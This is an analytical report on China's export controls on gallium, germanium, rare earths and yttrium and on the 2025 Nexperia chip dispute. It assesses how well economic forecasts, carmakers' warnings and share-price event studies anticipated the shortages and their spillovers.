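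US gallium consumption in 2025 was 4% below the 2022 level and slightly above that of 2024, which favours the forecasts of little disruption. After the first controls, chipmakers told investors to expect "no material impact", and CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* (2023) argued that China lacked a monopoly over the supply chain because most of its output served its own industry. In late 2024 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that there were other sources of gallium in the world. US consumers' stocks rose from 2.8 tonnes in 2022 to 3.4 tonnes, about two months' use, at the end of 2025. Reserves were smaller outside the United States, and USGS's *Gallium* (2025) noted that stocks outside China were running down in 2024.

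The official consumption figure excludes the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs. CSIS estimates that including it raises US use to as much as 200 tonnes a year, ten times the official figure. Gallium arsenide is about 48% gallium by weight, so the wafers imported in 2022 contained roughly 200 tonnes of gallium and those imported in 2025 roughly 50.

Chinese controls probably explain only part of that fall. Most of it came in 2023, when the controls were in force for only five months. Before then, China had supplied less than 5% of America's gallium arsenide imports. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, an Indian study by the Takshashila Institution, suggests that American wafer makers filled the gap, but if they had filled much of it, reported gallium consumption should have risen by far more than it did.

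### Why a ban on one country is a poor test

The forecast of a $3.4 billion loss assumed that China would stop all exports and that the United States would bear a proportional share of the shortage. A ban on sales only to the United States can leave American supply unchanged, even without smuggling. Suppose the world outside China uses 100 tonnes of a metal a year, of which 60 come from China, and the United States uses 10. If China stops all exports, 40 tonnes are left, and the American share falls from 10 tonnes to 4. If China bans sales only to the United States, the other countries can use all 60 Chinese tonnes and 30 tonnes from elsewhere, which leaves 10 tonnes of non-Chinese metal for American buyers.

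China tried to limit rerouting. The December 2024 ban also prohibited companies in other countries from passing Chinese gallium and germanium on to the United States, and in May 2025 more than ten Chinese ministries began a joint crackdown on smuggling and transshipment. CSIS warned that foreign suppliers might drop their American customers to avoid losing access to Chinese metal. American gallium imports more than doubled in 2025, so any such withdrawal from the gallium trade was too small to show in the annual figures. Customs data don't show how much of the imported gallium was originally Chinese, but Japan, one of the main suppliers, gets about 60% of the raw material for its gallium refineries from China.

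Rerouting worked less well for germanium. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, and the rise in dioxide imports offset less than half of that drop. The Takshashila Institution concludes that American germanium consumption was probably unharmed, citing recycling, the national stockpile and metal bought in earlier years. That may be right, but USGS has published no consumption figure since 2021 to check it against.

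Even if the bans had cut off supply completely, the national loss would have been almost impossible to verify. The estimated loss for gallium alone, $3.1 billion, is about 0.013% of US GDP, far too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the economy. The events of 2023 to 2025 can test the forecast's prices and quantities, but not its headline estimate of the national loss.

### Estimates of $8 billion and $602 billion

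Soon after the first controls, Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs warned in a CSIS report, *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, that losing 30% of the gallium supply could reduce US output by $602 billion, or 2.1% of GDP. That is nearly 200 times what Nassar and colleagues later estimated for the loss of all China's gallium exports.

CSIS quoted the $602 billion from a 2022 analysis by USGS experts, apparently the model published that year in *A model to assess industry vulnerability to disruptions in mineral commodity supplies* (Manley, Alonso and Nassar, 2022). Nassar then led the 2024 study, which lists that model's weaknesses. The older model lacked the threshold that spares products made without the mineral, and it did not account for how much of a mineral the country uses. Two minerals used by the same industries in the same proportions would therefore get the same result even if one market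 were a thousand times larger.

Reported US gallium consumption never fell by anything close to 30%, so the $602 billion estimate was never tested. It is still doubtful because of its method.

In 2025 CSIS cited the newer study and wrote that a full embargo on gallium could cost $8 billion. That is close to the top of the study's range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. A policymaker who read only the CSIS brief would have expected a loss more than twice the study's central estimate of $3.1 billion, which CSIS did not mention.

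CSIS was more successful in describing the market. It noticed that gallium had split into two markets, with prices outside China nearly double those inside by early 2024. By November 2026, gallium cost twelve times as much abroad as in China, according to Huxiu's *比中国贵125倍，欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (2026), a Chinese business site's account of the shortages. China had suspended the ban on sales to the United States a year earlier, so a forecast that prices would return to normal once the ban ended would have been wrong. Exporters still needed licences for every country. The ban on supplying the American military also stayed in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms.

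### The rare earth controls of April 2025

In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. This affected many countries at once, so shipments were harder to reroute than under the gallium ban. The fall in trade with the United States was still hard to measure. It was 69% in Chinese export data and 37% in American import data.

A forecast of output depends heavily on which of these figures it uses. In the simple formula for rare earths, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, a 37% cut reduces output by 0.2% and a 69% cut reduces it by 24%. A 24% loss is impossible for a whole economy, but an analyst who took the export figure as the loss to factories would have made a large error even with a perfect model.

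Besides the stoppages at Ford and Suzuki, Maruti Suzuki cut its production targets in India, and Bajaj Auto warned of a possible "zero month" in August. China's exports recovered after about two months, and supply pressures stayed mild even in industries that rely heavily on rare earths.

Forecasters gave almost no usable warning of these stoppages. Carnegie's February forecast named rare earths as a possible target, and Combs predicted how China would behave, but neither predicted which plants would close or when. Bajaj Auto could at least name a month because it knew its own stocks. Outside analysts rarely have that information, and companies have little reason to publish it before they are in trouble.

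### Yttrium, the shortage that lasted

China's total rare earth exports recovered in mid-2025 after falling for two months, but the shortage of yttrium, one of the seven controlled rare earths, got worse. Yttrium is used in coatings that protect turbine blades from heat and the inside of chipmaking machines from plasma, the electrically charged gas that etches silicon. The Nation's *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce* reports that China shipped 333 tonnes of yttrium products to the United States in the eight months before the controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, a fall of 95%.

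Few forecasters had singled out yttrium. Trivium's ranking treated all rare earths as one mineral, and samarium came first in the 2025 USGS ranking by expected loss. Carmakers' troubles had drawn attention to magnets, which depend mainly on other rare earths. Yttrium was also too cheap to stand out in trade statistics. At the late-2024 price of about $8 a kilogram, those 333 tonnes would have cost roughly $2.7 million. The export figures that Aguilar and colleagues used measure value and include magnets, so yttrium exports could almost stop without visibly changing the total.

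Its price changed dramatically:

- By November 2025 yttrium had reached $126 a kilogram, according to PC Gamer's *A vital rare earth element you've probably never heard of has surged* (2025).
- By February 2026 the price was 69 times its old level, according to Reuters' *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage* (2026), which also reported a shortage of scandium.
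- By November 2026 yttrium oxide cost about $1,150 a kilogram in Europe and $9 in China, a gap of about 125 times, according to Huxiu.

The effects on production were much milder. When the yttrium shortage became widely known in late 2025, one chip industry source rated its severity "9 out of 10". In DZRH's *A new rare earth crisis is brewing as yttrium shortages spread*, Richard Thurston, the head of Great Lakes Semiconductor, made a more careful forecast of longer production times, higher costs and less efficient equipment, but thought immediate shutdowns unlikely.

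Thurston was right about the shutdowns. By February 2026 two North American firms that use yttrium to make coatings had paused production for lack of material, and another company in the same supply chain had run out. But the shortage had not yet disrupted the output of jet engines or chips, according to Fine Day Radio's *Critical material shortages hit US aerospace and chip industries despite trade deal*. One of the coating firms had started turning away small and foreign customers to keep supplying engine makers.

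The coating firm protected its most important customers and left others with nothing. That choice explains much of the gap between the price and the damage. It limits the harm to large manufacturers and to GDP, but the harm to small buyers may be severe and go unrecorded.

It also helps explain why stocks lasted longer than the two to six months press reports had suggested. The coating firms ran short about ten months after the controls began. A stock measured in months of normal use lasts longer when sellers ration it, and some yttrium was still arriving from other countries. The head of the mining company Aclara thinks much of the yttrium on sale outside China in late 2026 was exported before the controls began, but nobody knows how much remains.

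### Japan in 2026

China's January 2026 ban on dual-use exports for Japanese military use at first resembled earlier episodes. Aguilar and colleagues describe local price spikes and temporary production pauses at major carmakers, but no broad or lasting disruption.

Later figures for yttrium are much worse. In the first nine months of 2026, China exported 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. Japan turned to South Korea, the United States and others, but its total imports fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. These figures imply that other suppliers roughly tripled their sales to Japan but replaced only about a fifth of what China withheld. Germany, by comparison, replaced about four-fifths of its lost Russian gas. In September 2026, Japan paid 64 times as much per kilogram as a year before.

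Some of the damage fell on China itself. In April 2026 the Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku opened a sales office in Shenyang, China. It planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into protective coating material in Japan and sell the material to China's chip equipment industry. By August the company had no yttrium to spare for exports to China, and its president said the office might have to close.

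In October 2026 Japanese officials and trading executives warned that the yttrium shortage could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months unless supply improved, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, rejected the warning. In November the chipmaker Kioxia and the engine parts maker IHI said their production was unaffected so far. By early December it was too soon to tell whether the warning was right, and outsiders can't easily judge it because Japan keeps the size of its rare metal reserves secret. Most new projects in Japan, the United States and Europe will not add yttrium before 2027 or 2028, so the outcome depends heavily on those reserves.

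### Prices, volumes, stoppages and national output

Forecasts of national output look the most accurate, excluding the $602 billion figure. Nothing in these episodes has contradicted the economists who expected small losses. But this was an easy test, because most of the predicted losses were too small to detect and the severe, lasting cut-offs that would cause large losses have not happened.

Volume forecasts were moderately accurate for broad totals and poor for single materials. Optimists were right that the United States would find gallium metal elsewhere, and total rare earth exports recovered within months. The same optimism would have been wrong for yttrium, because China had been supplying Japan with hundreds of tonnes a year and other producers could not replace that supply. Trade is easiest to reroute when the banned buyer is small compared with the rest of the market, as the United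 States is for gallium metal.

Forecasters almost always predicted the direction of prices correctly, but their worst numerical errors were about the size of the change. When buyers can hardly reduce their use of a mineral, a modest error about supply leads to a much larger error about price. In the germanium equation, a shortage of 5% raises the price by 23%, a shortage of 15% nearly doubles it, and a shortage of 25% more than triples it. A forecaster who is unsure whether holders of stockpiles will sell should therefore give a very wide price range, even with a good estimate of demand.

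Forecasts of plant stoppages are the hardest to judge, because hardly any were specific enough to be proved wrong. Warnings that industries were at risk within months didn't name plants or give probabilities. Prices were little help in predicting stoppages. Yttrium became more than a hundred times as expensive, but engine and chip factories kept running because they need so little of it that they can pay almost any price. The firms that stopped were smaller ones further up the supply chain, and a forecaster would have needed to know their stocks and customers to predict this.

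## Was the fallout of the Nexperia seizure foreseen?

In October 2025 car factories began to run short of Nexperia's chips, which cost a few cents each. Jet-engine makers could keep running by paying a hundred times the old price for yttrium, but carmakers could not replace the chips quickly just by paying more. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes diodes, transistors and other simple "legacy" chips with older production processes. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese electronics group Wingtech acquired a majority in December 2019.

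### The order of events

Press accounts disagree about who acted first. Most of the dates below come from a timeline that the Dutch economy minister sent to parliament (Karremans, 2025, in *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | The ministry receives the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive is moving money, technology and know-how to a foreign company he controls |
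| 25 September | The minister decides in principle to intervene |
| 29 September | The United States publishes the affiliates rule, which covers Nexperia because Wingtech is on the Entity List |
| 30 September | The minister issues the order and informs Britain, Germany, the United States and China |
| 1–2 October | Nexperia directors go to court, which suspends the chief executive |
| 4 October | China tells the Netherlands that an export control on Nexperia takes effect that day |
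| 7 October | The court confirms the suspension and puts all but one of the shares under a trustee |
| 12 October | The order becomes public |
| 26 October | Nexperia's head office stops sending wafers to its Chinese plant |
| 1 November | The White House announces that China will let the chips flow again |
| 10 November | The United States suspends the affiliates rule |
| 19 November | The Netherlands suspends its order |
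| 11 February 2026 | The court orders a full investigation of the company and keeps its own measures in place |

The official papers disagree on some dates. The timeline puts the chief executive's suspension on 2 October, but the minister's written answers, published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025), give 1 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives both 20 and 30 September as the publication date of the affiliates rule, though 20 September is probably a misprint. These discrepancies don't change the sequence, in which three measures hit the same company within four days and China then responded.

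In answers that the Tweede Kamer (2025) published in November, Karremans described China's measure as a licence requirement for all Nexperia products made in China. Many people called it an export ban, and it had the same effect on buyers as one until officials began to issue licences.

It is less clear which step provoked China. Karremans gave three different accounts. In November he wrote that the order had partly prompted China's measure. In the parliamentary debate of 4 December, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, he questioned whether all the consequences stemmed from the order. Two weeks later, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, he wrote that the order had led to China's response. Several members of parliament said that the nearly simultaneous steps by Washington, the minister and the court could easily look coordinated.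 Karremans denied any American pressure. But if Beijing saw the steps as one joint action, it was reacting to more than the order that Dutch officials had weighed.

### From Europe to Dongguan and back

Nexperia makes many of its wafers, the thin discs of silicon that carry the circuits, in Hamburg and Manchester. Its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into individual chips, seal them in protective packages and test them. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

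With 70% of its chips shipping from Dongguan, Nexperia had little room to shift work to its other plants. Even if those plants raised their output by half after Dongguan stopped, the company would ship only 45 chips for every 100 it had shipped before. The Dutch order could keep wafer production in Europe, but most of the finished chips still had to come from a Chinese factory.

Cars use such chips in their lights, window motors, airbags, brakes and engine controls. A carmaker can't simply fit another brand, because many of these systems affect safety. The industry's usual standard for diodes and transistors, AEC-Q101, includes 1,000-hour stress tests, which take about six weeks. The parts maker and the carmaker then do their own checks.

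On 16 October 2025, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, said that its members already bought similar chips from other suppliers, but that approving those suppliers for particular components and expanding production would take several months. It said stocks of Nexperia chips would last only a few weeks.

In the December debate, the opposition politician Van der Lee doubted that there had been an acute threat to supply before the minister intervened, since many other companies make legacy chips. That is a good argument about supply over a year or two, but a factory that needs a particular approved diode within weeks can't wait for another maker's diode to pass the tests.

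### What the minister knew

The Dutch government knew that Beijing had an interest in Nexperia. The ministry had been discussing Nexperia's ownership with the company since late 2023 and with the Chinese authorities since July 2025. Some of the proposed remedies needed China's consent, including an independent supervisory board and the sale of a substantial minority stake.

The government also had reason to expect retaliation, because China had restricted gallium and germanium three days after the final Dutch controls of 2023. Karremans, when asked what risk he had seen of a Chinese export measure, replied that he had known beforehand that the order was sensitive. He therefore informed China quickly and stressed that the order was aimed at the chief executive's conduct.

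Nexperia's importance was also known. Two days after the order became public, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025) described the company's market position as crucial and mentioned its important plants in Asia. In a letter of 19 November, the ministry added that a considerable part of European industry depended on Nexperia's chips.

The minister, Karremans, based his case for the order on the split of production between Europe and Asia. Europe made wafers that the Asian plants needed, and Europe needed the chips that those plants finished. He argued that both sides had an interest in continued supply as long as each depended on the other. If the chief executive moved the European production away, only Europe would still be dependent.

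This argument implied that mutual dependence would keep chip supplies going, which proved wrong within four days of the order. It was a better guide to how long China would hold out. Karremans pointed out that Chinese carmakers also use the chips, and China began to relax its measure after about a month. But stocks were so low that a month was enough to stop some factories.

Karremans said that officials had considered several scenarios and the likelihood of each. They had designed the order to allow, and require, normal production and exports to continue. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the statement that made the order public on 12 October, gave the same assurance about production eight days after China imposed its export control. The assurance was accurate about the order's terms, but the danger came from China's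 response.

Karremans said in the debate that events had not taken the course officials initially judged most likely. He also said that he informed the European Commission once he knew that European industry would be affected, which implies that he did not expect a serious effect when he signed the order.

When members of parliament asked for the economic analysis behind the decision, Karremans described what Europe would have lost without the order but named no study. Asked whether he had anticipated disruption at the Chinese plants and which precautions he had prepared with European partners, he replied that officials had considered possible consequences and their likelihood, and that confidential company data prevented him from saying more. The public papers mention no survey of carmakers' stocks and no plan for a shortage. A thorough analysis may still exist, because the advice is classified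 and members received a closed briefing on 27 November.

A forecast that a severe response was "not the most likely" outcome may have been reasonable. Officials could also have accepted the risk knowingly, if they were sure Europe would otherwise lose the production for good. But even a 30% chance that car factories would have to stop would have justified serious preparation.

### Secrecy and its costs

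Karremans considered informing other European governments beforehand but decided against it because he feared that the chief executive would hear of the plan and speed up the transfers. The concern was legitimate, but secrecy also kept the government from consulting the carmakers and parts suppliers who knew how many chips they had in stock.

It also explains why outside analysts didn't predict China's response to the order. They learned of both the order and the response on or after 12 October. At most they could have predicted that China would respond to the affiliates rule, which was public from 29 September. Combs's correct forecast that China would extend its controls beyond minerals was far too general to warn a carmaker about diodes.

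Dutch and American officials had discussed Nexperia for months. According to Karremans, the talks mainly concerned Dutch fears that the affiliates rule would harm the company, a direct effect of the American rule. The opposition politician Dassen said that US officials had also warned in June that the chief executive had no future at the company. Karremans would not disclose what else the officials had discussed, so it isn't publicly known whether Washington foresaw that China would block the chips.

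Some developments were hard to foresee even with full access. Karremans did not know whether Nexperia's directors would go to court. When they did, the court suspended the chief executive about a day later, which Karremans said had never happened so quickly.

The most damaging surprise was that Nexperia China began to act independently as China's export control took effect, and the head office lost control of the company's largest assembly plant. No public document from before the order mentions this possibility. It was at least imaginable, because the Dutch order worked through the head office's control over its subsidiaries, and so needed managers in China to obey a Dutch head office in a dispute with their Chinese owner.

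The split created a second interruption that no government had ordered. The head office stopped wafer shipments to Dongguan on 26 October, saying the Chinese unit had not kept to its payment terms. From then on, restoring supply required China to license exports and the two halves of Nexperia to trade with each other again. In December Karremans was still seeking guarantees that Nexperia China would pay for European wafers and that the head office would deliver them.

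### The carmakers' warnings

On 16 October ACEA warned that the shortage could halt production. On 29 October it said assembly lines might be only days from stopping. Germany's car industry association gave similar warnings.

The largest publicly reported losses were at the Japanese carmaker Honda. It stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and cut production in the United States and Canada. In November it estimated that it would lose about 110,000 vehicles and 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) in operating profit for the financial year because of the shortage. Nissan allowed for a loss of 25 billion yen. The parts maker Bosch cut working hours at plants in Germany and Portugal.

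Honda had planned to sell about 3.6 million cars that year, so the lost vehicles were about 3% of the total. The lost profit works out to 1.36 million yen, or around $9,000, for each car not built. The missing chips would have cost a few cents each. Honda estimated its losses in the middle of the crisis, but even half the amount would be far more than the price of the chips.

ACEA was right that the shortage could stop car plants, but too pessimistic about how soon this would happen across the European industry. Exports from Dongguan resumed around 7 November, nine days after the association had warned that stoppages could be "days" away, and the first chips still had to reach the factories. Most European assembly lines kept running in the meantime. Companies apparently found more stock, or more substitutes, than they had expected in October. ACEA was also pressing governments for a quick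 settlement, which gave it a reason to stress the most urgent cases.

Its broader warning, that production would halt if shipments did not resume, remains untested because China began to grant exemptions. In early December Karremans reported that many companies were receiving licences, although China had not lifted the control. Stocks and substitutes seem to have kept most European plants running through the first weeks of November, and the licences probably prevented much larger losses after that.

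The relief came too late for Honda's North American plants. Around the New Year, about two months after the White House announcement, Honda also paused plants in Japan and China because it lacked chips. A forecaster who treated the announcement as the end of the shortage would have been right about most carmakers, but not about Honda, one of the largest.

### Why an industry table would have missed it

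Nexperia had sales of about $2 billion in 2024, when the world chip market was worth around $630 billion. Losing 70% of Nexperia's output would therefore remove

0.7 × 2 ÷ 630 ≈ 0.2%

of the world's chips by value. An input-output table has a single row for chips or, more often, for electronics as a whole. With a fixed recipe, 0.2% fewer chips would mean 0.2% fewer cars. The table treats a missing diode as a tiny reduction in a large pool of interchangeable chips, when for the carmaker it is one part that the car can't do without.

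Trade statistics would not have helped much. Wafers go from Germany to China and return as finished chips, which looks like ordinary trade, and the figures don't identify which chips have no approved replacement. Even firm-level network models would show only that Nexperia sells to Bosch and Bosch sells to carmakers.

A useful forecast needed data on individual parts: which Nexperia chips a vehicle contains, where Nexperia packages each one, which replacements the carmaker has already approved, and how many weeks of stock remain. Suppose a car uses 200 types of Nexperia chip and 140 of them pass through Dongguan. If 80% of those have an approved replacement in good supply, 28 types do not. Suppose also that each of the 28 has a 95% chance of lasting until shipments resume. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 28 last is

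0.95²⁸ ≈ 24%.

A purchasing manager could be confident about every single chip and still face a three in four chance that the production line stops.

No single company had all of this information. Nexperia knew where it packaged each chip, and parts makers knew which chips were in their brake controllers and lighting units. Carmakers often buy those units complete and may not know which chips they contain.

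The Dutch ministry could have asked Nexperia what share of its shipments left from Dongguan without revealing its plans. The two had been in talks for almost two years, and the question would have fitted into discussions about security of supply. The answer, about 70%, would have shown that China could stop most deliveries at a single factory. Estimating stocks would have been harder, but after the 2021 chip shortage the ministry could have assumed that they would last weeks rather than months.

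### The dispute in December 2026

When the Dutch government suspended the order, it welcomed China's steps to restore supply as a sign of goodwill. It kept the option of reinstating the order. The court's measures remained in force, and the two halves of the company stayed separate.

Nexperia China started looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt a supply chain within China and resumed operations at Dongguan. In the debate nine months earlier, Dassen had asked how long China would need to replace the European wafers, and whether the intervention would speed this up. Karremans declined to give an estimate in public, but argued that China would have gained the capacity even faster if he had let the chief executive move it there. Nobody can test that claim, but the dependence that the order was meant to preserve had clearly weakened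 within a year.

Both sides have since put a price on the damage:

- Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others for carrying out what it calls discriminatory Dutch restrictions, according to the China Daily report *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026).
- Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, the former chief executive and its own Chinese arm. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) adds that a Dutch court has granted it an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU.

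Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that Nexperia alleges the defendants disrupted its business by building a separate supply chain in China, and that Wingtech rejects both the allegations and the $2 billion sum. Neither company's claim measures what the shortage cost Nexperia's customers.

In November 2026 the Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia and its managers, as Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports. The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia then planned to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, while the officials deny planning to divide the company.

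The size of the stake matters because of the affiliates rule, which the United States has suspended only through 10 January 2027. The bureau can reinstate the rule without first inviting public comment. It has not yet considered the comments on the original rule but says it will do so in future rulemaking. If the suspension lapses and Wingtech has sold only a minority stake, the rule's 50% ownership threshold would still cover Nexperia, assuming US officials continue to count the shares held by the trustee as Wingtech's. If a majority has been sold to an unlisted buyer, the rule would no longer cover Nexperia.

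## Do financial markets see the spillovers coming?

In the Nexperia dispute, the relevant facts were scattered among chipmakers, parts suppliers and carmakers. Markets might combine such knowledge better than any analyst can, because people who know of a coming shortage can profit by selling a carmaker's shares or buying metal early, and their trades move public prices. If so, prices should move before governments announce restrictions, and the shares of the companies that will suffer most should fall furthest.

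### How an event study works

Economists test this with event studies, which measure how far a share moved beyond its normal behaviour. They first take a period before the event, called the estimation window, and use it to work out how the share usually responds to the market:

normal return = α + β × market return

Here α (alpha) is the share's average daily drift and β (beta) is how strongly it moves with the market. EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* explains that the estimation window must end before the event window begins, or the event would distort the estimate of the share's normal behaviour.

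The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one, and the daily figures add up to the cumulative abnormal return. Take an invented chip supplier with an α of 0 and a β of 1.5, whose Chinese customer joins the Entity List on day 0:

| Day | Market return | Normal return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0% | −3.0% | −6.0% | −3.0% |
| 1 | +0.4% | +0.6% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
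| 2 | −0.2% | −0.3% | +0.7% | +1.0% |
| Total | −1.8% | −2.7% | −5.2% | −2.5% |

The share lost about 5.2%, but the falling market explains more than half of that.

A single share's price movement is weak evidence, because a share that moves 2% a day for company-specific reasons will typically drift by about 9% over 20 trading days (2% × √20). Averaging 250 independent cases reduces that noise to about 0.6%.

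The result also mixes surprise with cost. If investors already gave the control a probability of p, and it will cost the company a share L of its value, then

fall on announcement = (1 − p) × L.

If a control cuts a company's value by 10% and investors already thought it 60% likely, the share price falls by only about 4% on the day the control is announced. The shares lost the other 6% earlier, as the control came to seem more likely. A share price that doesn't move on the day may therefore mean either that the control can't hurt the company or that investors expected it.

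The method can miss retaliation cascades because it treats any loss that hits the whole market as part of the normal return. A cascade that hurt every company in proportion to its β would produce no abnormal returns. Abnormal returns are also only descriptive, as *Event Studies*, an online methods guide, points out. Interpreting them as the effect of a control requires further assumptions, for instance that no other news moved the same shares that week.

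### Suppliers of blacklisted companies

When the United States blacklists a Chinese company, the company's American suppliers lose a customer, a second-order effect that is easy to foresee. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 US suppliers. In the 20 days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares lost an average of 2.5% relative to their normal returns, or $857 million for the average supplier, with most of the loss in the first few days. Multiplying that average by 156 gives the study's total of about $130 billion.

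In the ten days before the announcement, the average abnormal return was −0.6% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to +0.3%). Crosignani and colleagues see no evidence that prices moved early, though the interval does not rule out a sizeable move. Even so, most of the fall came after the announcement, so investors generally had not worked out which companies Washington would list next.

Investors were right that the listings would hurt suppliers. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% relative to similar exporters to China. Banks gave them fewer term loans, at higher interest rates and for shorter periods. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, and did not make up the loss with new customers elsewhere within three years.

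One design choice, however, makes investors look better at predicting the spillovers. In the main comparisons of revenue and employment, Crosignani and colleagues counted a supplier only if its share price had reacted worst to the first listing of its customer. This removed the 17 of 156 cases in which the first listing mattered less to the supplier. The results for the full sample are similar but noisier.

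*Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026) reports a less negative result for the restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Bai and Li studied the profits of 545 American suppliers and comparable firms from 2015 to 2023, and found no significant effect on the affected firms' return on assets as a group. They argue that accounts show how firms actually performed, while share prices reflect investors' expectations, sentiment and noise.

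The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bai and Li's affected group includes companies that began supplying Huawei after the restrictions, whose return on assets was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than their peers'. Companies that stopped supplying Huawei tended to have many other customers in its industry, which would have limited their losses. A firm can also lose sales and shrink without becoming less profitable per dollar of assets. Investors seem to have judged the direction of the effect correctly, but the evidence doesn't settle whether 2.5% was the right amount.

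The policy also has effects beyond the suppliers' losses. One contributor to CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a debate about the New York Fed findings, accepted that controls reduce American firms' sales but argued that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, losing sales does less harm than having foreign competitors step in with their own products and help China catch up.

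### Further along the supply chain

The best test of whether investors look past the first link is the US ban of 2018 on supplying ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company. Jacobs, Singhal and Zhan (2022), in *Stock market reaction to global supply chain disruptions*, measured abnormal returns for several groups, both when the ban began and when Washington reversed it four weeks later:

| Group | Ban | Reversal |
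|---|---|---|
| ZTE's US suppliers | −3.33% | +1.56% |
| ZTE's non-US suppliers | Not significant | +1.72% |
| Suppliers of those suppliers | −0.40% | – |
| ZTE's business customers | +0.66% | – |
| ZTE's competitors | +1.34% | +1.35% |

The loss two links away from ZTE was about an eighth of the loss at the first link. Roughly this difference would be expected even if investors did not neglect the more distant firms, because exposure to ZTE shrinks at each link. If a component maker earns 10% of its revenue from ZTE and buys a tenth of one foundry's output, only about 1% of the foundry's revenue depends on ZTE.

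The rise in the share prices of ZTE's customers is harder to explain, because these companies stood to lose a source of equipment and spare parts. Investors either missed the danger or thought the companies could easily buy from someone else.

The reversal column is also somewhat suspect. Competitors' shares rose after both ZTE's ban and its rescue, though it is unlikely that both events helped them. Non-US suppliers' shares also rose after the rescue, though they had not clearly fallen after the ban. Some broader good news, perhaps about the trade dispute, probably lifted the whole sector that week. If so, the US suppliers' partial recovery is weak evidence of whether their first fall was too large.

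Investors paid close attention to how much each company depended on ZTE. Shares in Oclaro, an optical parts maker that expected more than 10% of its quarterly revenue to come from ZTE, fell over 15% in a day, while Qualcomm's fell 1.5%, according to RCR Wireless. Three other optical and chip companies, Inphi, Finisar and NeoPhotonics, fell 4 to 6% although they sold more to Huawei than to ZTE, according to *US tech stocks tumble after ban on Chinese smartphone maker* by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Their investors may have guessed that Huawei would be targeted next, and the US government did put Huawei on the Entity List about a year later.

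Some evidence also suggests that investors expect the target to adapt. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a preliminary study by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), found that when Washington lists a Chinese company, its American suppliers' shares fall and its Chinese suppliers' shares rise. The samples were 160 American and 126 Chinese suppliers, according to a poster of the study. The Chinese gains make sense because Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies formed new links with suppliers at home. These replacements were imperfect, as Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found significant falls in the listed companies' own revenue, employment and assets.

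Two further studies support the view that investors look beyond direct trade. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2018) traced losses in American share prices during the 2018–2019 tariff war through companies' suppliers and customers as well as their own trade with China. Investors' calm about ZTE's non-US suppliers also fits what later happened in Japan. According to VoxEU, exports by Huawei's Japanese suppliers fell when Washington tightened its chip rules against Huawei in 2020, but the suppliers sold more elsewhere and their overall performance barely suffered.

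These studies all cover American restrictions, and China did not respond to most of them with mineral controls. The studies therefore mainly measure lost sales and provide little evidence on whether investors can foresee retaliation.

### Share prices and rare earths

In *Chokepoint*, Ostry (2026) examined how the shares of 5,803 companies in the United States, Japan, Europe, Australia and Canada moved after 29 news events between 2021 and October 2025 that tightened or eased the supply of rare earths. After news of tighter supply, shares of companies in industries that use rare earths did worse than those of other companies by 0.13 percentage points on the day, 1.2 points after 30 days and 1.9 points after 90 days. The other companies' shares fell too, by about 5% after 90 days. Ostry suggests that the shocks spread through supply chains or the wider economy.

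The relative damage measured on the first day was only about a fifteenth of the damage measured over the following months. This would be strong evidence that markets are slow to price spillovers if the timing of the events didn't offer another explanation. Of the 29 events, 22 happened in 2025, so many of the 90-day periods overlap. Ten of them eased supply between mid-May and the end of July, when American shares were in the middle of a 35% climb from their April low (Kim, 2025, *Wall Street tumbles in its worst day since April*). Some of that climb is therefore included in the estimated effect of the rare earth news.

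Comparing users with non-users removes the average movement of the market, but Ostry doesn't estimate how strongly each share moves with the market (its β). Chip and car-part makers may have risen faster than other companies only because the market was strong. The industry results also give reason for doubt. Battery makers showed the largest losses, though lithium-ion batteries contain almost no rare earths, while oil refiners, which use rare earths in catalysts, showed little reaction.

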